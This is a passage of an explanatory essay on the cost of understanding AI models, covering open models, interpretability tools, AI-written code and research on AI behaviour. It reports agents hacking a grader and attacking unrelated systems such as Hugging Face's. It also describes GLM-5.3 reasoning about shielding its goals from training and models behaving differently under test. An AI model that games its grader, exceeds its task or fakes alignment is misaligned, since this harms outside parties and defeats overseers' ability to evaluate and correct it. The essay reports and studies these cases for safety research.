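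OpenAI, which also does interpretability research, had a more serious incident. Amodei said that a large group of its AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. He warned that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

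One of the Safety Index's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability as the main safety method because "detection is not prevention." A developer that finds a dangerous tendency still has to remove it or limit what the model can access. The reviewer added that studying a model's internals leaves out the setting in which people use it. A model connected to the internet can do harm that it could not do in a closed test environment, and engineers can restrict its access without knowing why it behaves as it does.

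Anthropic's knowledge of its models is also hard for anyone else to check. Since September, the company has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The evaluators are also meant to report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

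## Whether cheap compute also buys understanding

Cheaper compute may let more developers build systems they can't explain, but it also lets more researchers retrain those systems, examine their internal workings and test them for faults. A university group can now retrain a billion-parameter language model for roughly $2,000. Outsiders can afford far less of this work near the frontier, and developers withhold much of what it requires. Leading developers may also be losing some of their engineering knowledge, because AI does a growing share of the work of building AI.

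### Models that outsiders can retrain

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it, but finding out why it behaves as it does takes more than the parameters. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models of different sizes for research. Since 2024, the nonprofit institute Ai2 has released the OLMo models, which Lambert helped build. The Marin project also publishes fully open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything.

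A researcher who has the data and code can test an explanation by experiment. Suppose a model keeps repeating a false claim about a medicine. The researcher can remove every document that contains the claim, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. The researcher can also save copies of the model throughout training. Outsiders could not get such copies of AlphaZero.

Retraining a small model no longer takes a large cluster. EleutherAI trained the billion-parameter Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated in *$100K or 100 Days* that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Most of the saving came from better software settings, since the same four chips would take 41 days with the default ones. Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few timed training steps, so an actual run might take longer.

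They also estimated 16 days on two H100s. That is 768 H100-hours, or about $2,100 at the average rental price of October 2026. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 32 days on eight H100s and cost about $17,000.

Such experiments can correct what developers believe about their own methods. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and researchers credited much of its success to the formula it was trained to optimize. Controlled experiments later showed that the formula mattered less than they had thought. OpenAI knew enough engineering to build CLIP, but it took these later experiments to learn why it worked. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too early because the experiments came late, and that more small groups should be able to run such experiments.

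### What academics can afford

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting computers. Fifty-seven percent used GPUs to analyse models, while only 17 percent pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey was small and recruited respondents through word of mouth and social media.

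A larger study gave the same typical figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers that eight major conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The papers are about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. The median paper used four GPUs, although a few very large projects raised the average to 46. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used, and when Hao and colleagues asked researchers from 140 papers, 65 said they had used more than they reported. The true median may therefore be somewhat higher.

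Only 13 percent of these papers were about pre-training. Most of the others studied how finished models behave or how to adapt them, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often. In the study's full collection of about 6,500 papers, including some that were rejected or withdrawn, universities led about 4,850 and companies about 1,430. But companies built nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Academics therefore publish most of the research on foundation models but depend on companies for the models.

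Cheaper chips alone won't close this gap. Training compute for notable models has grown about 5.3-fold a year, while the compute a fixed budget buys has grown only about 1.4-fold. An academic group with a fixed budget therefore falls behind by a factor of almost four every year. Four H100s would take about 80 years to perform DeepSeek-V3's final training run, even if the model fit in their memory.

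### The cost of looking inside

Sparse autoencoders, the tools that Anthropic used to find features in Claude, need training of their own. Let *x* be the activity at one place in a model. The autoencoder first converts it into a long list of features *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

f = σ(W₁ × x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂ × f + b₂.

Here σ is a function that sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to reduce

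loss = (rebuilt x − x)² + λ × (number of active features).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time, which makes them easier for people to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

One autoencoder covers one place in the network, so researchers need many to cover a whole model. In December 2025, Google published a set of them for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The set covers three places in every layer and includes related tools called transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation instead of rebuilding its activity. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than 20 times as many. Much of this is duplication, because Google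 trained versions of each tool with different sizes and settings.

The earlier Gemma Scope took about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The table shows what similar tools would cost for other models if that share stayed the same, excluding storage and salaries.

| Model | Final training run | Tools at 15 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
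| Pythia-1B | about $2,100 | about $300 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | about $840,000 |
| GPT-4 | up to $100 million | up to $15 million |

A week on four H100s costs about $1,800, so a typical academic group could afford the tools for Pythia-1B but not for the others.

The compute needed to explain a model, as a share of the compute used to train it, may change as models grow. Some features are spread over several layers, and tools that look at one layer at a time can miss part of them. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by connecting each layer with the later ones. If a model has twice as many layers, the transcoder needs four times as many parameters and, in the simplest design, four times as much computation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found a way to make the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers, but they trained cross-layer transcoders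 only for the two smallest Gemma models. Explaining a larger model clearly takes more compute, but it is less clear that it takes more relative to training, which also needs more compute as models grow.

Once somebody has paid for the tools and released them, everyone else can download them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) noted that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. Google's release removed that obstacle for its Gemma models, much as an open-weight release saves followers the cost of training. But outsiders can study only the models for which a rich company has provided tools. The tools are also imperfect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure their quality.

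### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Outsiders can also learn a lot about a model without examining its internals. In October 2026, two researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, were reading records of standard tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They found that the model's written reasoning occasionally included passages about how its actions might shape future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it sometimes included the idea that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and it also appeared in tests that did not mention training.

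Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It is worrying because a model with bad goals could behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them after release. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developer wanted.

This is knowledge of the trained model, and discovering it required access to the model and careful reading more than a large budget. Finding the cause of the reasoning is harder. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of elaborate thinking about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. To check this, they would want training records, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3 among what Z.ai had not disclosed. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to look for such reasoning throughout training, because a test of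 the finished model may come too late.

Some outsiders are getting closer to the training process by working with developers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo has also announced a pilot with OpenAI to run evaluations inside the company. These arrangements require the developer's consent, and cheaper compute does little to secure it.

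### Why knowledge lags behind the frontier

Most open releases leave out information that outsiders need. Mozilla reviewed 16 notable ones in August 2026 and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. An outsider can ask such a model questions and examine its parameters, but can't remove one source of data and retrain the model.

The models outsiders can study are also weaker than the ones they most need to understand. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and the best of them are too large for many researchers to run. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on a general capability index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

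Methods carry over to stronger models better than findings do. Sparse autoencoders have worked on models from both Google and Anthropic, but researchers can't tell from update-aware reasoning in GLM-5.3 how often a frontier model reasons in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from post-training. A researcher who repeats Pythia's pre-training learns little about post-training.

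They add that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. More compute lets outsiders run more tests, but if a model behaves differently whenever it is tested, the extra tests won't reveal how it behaves in real use.

### When AI builds AI

The leading developers have much better access to their models than outsiders do, but they may be giving up some engineering knowledge for speed. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relied on ratings from Anthropic's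 own models.

Decrypt reported in October that AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because a person can direct a change or correct part of it while AI writes nearly every line.

Neither figure measures how much a team knows about its code. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a day, and AI now writes 90 percent of its code. If the people still write 1,000 lines a day, AI adds another 9,000, which is probably more than they can read carefully, so they could know far less about their code than before. If the total has stayed at 1,000 lines, the people write only 100 and have plenty of time to read the other 900, so they could know about as much as before.

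Engineers have relied for decades on code they have never read, such as the compilers that translate their programs into instructions for a chip. That usually works because many people use the same compiler and report its faults. New code for training one company's next model gets much less outside testing, so the company's engineers have more reason to understand it.

The evidence for an elasticity of substitution below 1 between compute and engineering knowledge comes mostly from methods that people invented, such as the transformer. AI's work mainly requires compute, so if AI starts to invent methods of similar value, a developer can get better engineering by buying more compute. The elasticity will then be higher than that evidence suggests, and the knowledge might exist in the company's code and records without any employee having it.

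### Papers their authors cannot explain

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to deal with results that come without understanding. STOC, one of their leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools make it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone wants a solution. The organizers worried about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

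STOC's organizers limited each author to five submissions and made the papers and their authors' names public. Authors also have to submit a video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author should explain the main ideas and difficulties in 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI to prepare the presentation, so some could learn to give a good talk about a proof they only partly understand.

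The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, slightly more than the organizers expected. The increase doesn't show how many authors failed to understand their papers, since people who know the field well can also write more with AI's help.

These authors may lack domain theory, in this case mathematics. The consequences are limited because an expert can check a proof whether or not its author understands it. AI developers have no comparable way to prove that a trained model will behave safely, so gaps in their knowledge could matter more.

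### How to tell whether understanding has fallen

A fall in understanding would show up more clearly in what developers can explain, predict and repair than in the share of work done by AI, though that share is easy to count. A company could choose recent code changes at random and ask the engineer responsible for each one what would happen if someone altered a particular part. It could then make the alteration and check the answer. If engineers did worse each year on changes of similar difficulty, they would be losing engineering knowledge.

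To measure how well developers understand a trained model, a company could ask them to predict its failures before testing it. Each developer would give a probability that the model would fail a given test, and the company would grade these probabilities with the Brier score, which Wessel and colleagues used for forecasts of record heat. Developers could score well just by assuming that a new model will fail the same tests as the last one, so the company should compare their predictions with that assumption. If the developers' advantage shrank from one model to the next, they would understand the new model less well than the last.

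Anthropic's exercise with a planted fault could provide another measure. Repeating it every year, with equally well-hidden faults, would show whether teams were getting slower at finding them. Half the teams could work without AI. If only the teams without AI got slower, the company would still be able to find faults, but only while its AI tools were available and trustworthy. People may disagree about whether that counts as understanding less, but it would certainly leave the company more exposed if the fault were in the AI used for the search.

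### AI that explains and checks

AI may also help people understand more than they could without it. McDougall and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters to interpret the features in Gemma. They showed it some texts that activated a feature and others that did not, and asked for an explanation. They then gave it the explanation and a shuffled set of texts, and asked which ones would activate the feature. Accurate predictions suggest that the explanation describes well when the feature is active. Researchers have to test separately how the feature affects Gemma's answers, for example by strengthening it, as Anthropic did with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude.

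Theoretical computer scientists use AI to check work as well as to produce it. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini to check their papers for technical mistakes before submitting them to the 2026 conference. For 2027, reviewers may use language models to check proofs and understand technical details, but the organizers expect them to make their own judgments. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can make reviewing faster and better, even as papers written almost entirely by AI become more common.

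Developers can use compute to help people or models examine code, as well as to produce it. A developer that spends a tenth of its AI budget on explanations and checks may know more about its systems than it did when people wrote all the code. But a model trained much like the one it checks may miss the same faults.

People also have limited time to read the explanations. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and someone who spent five minutes on each would need more than 1,250 years of full-time work. Developers will have to rely on automated explanations for nearly all features and choose carefully which ones to check themselves.
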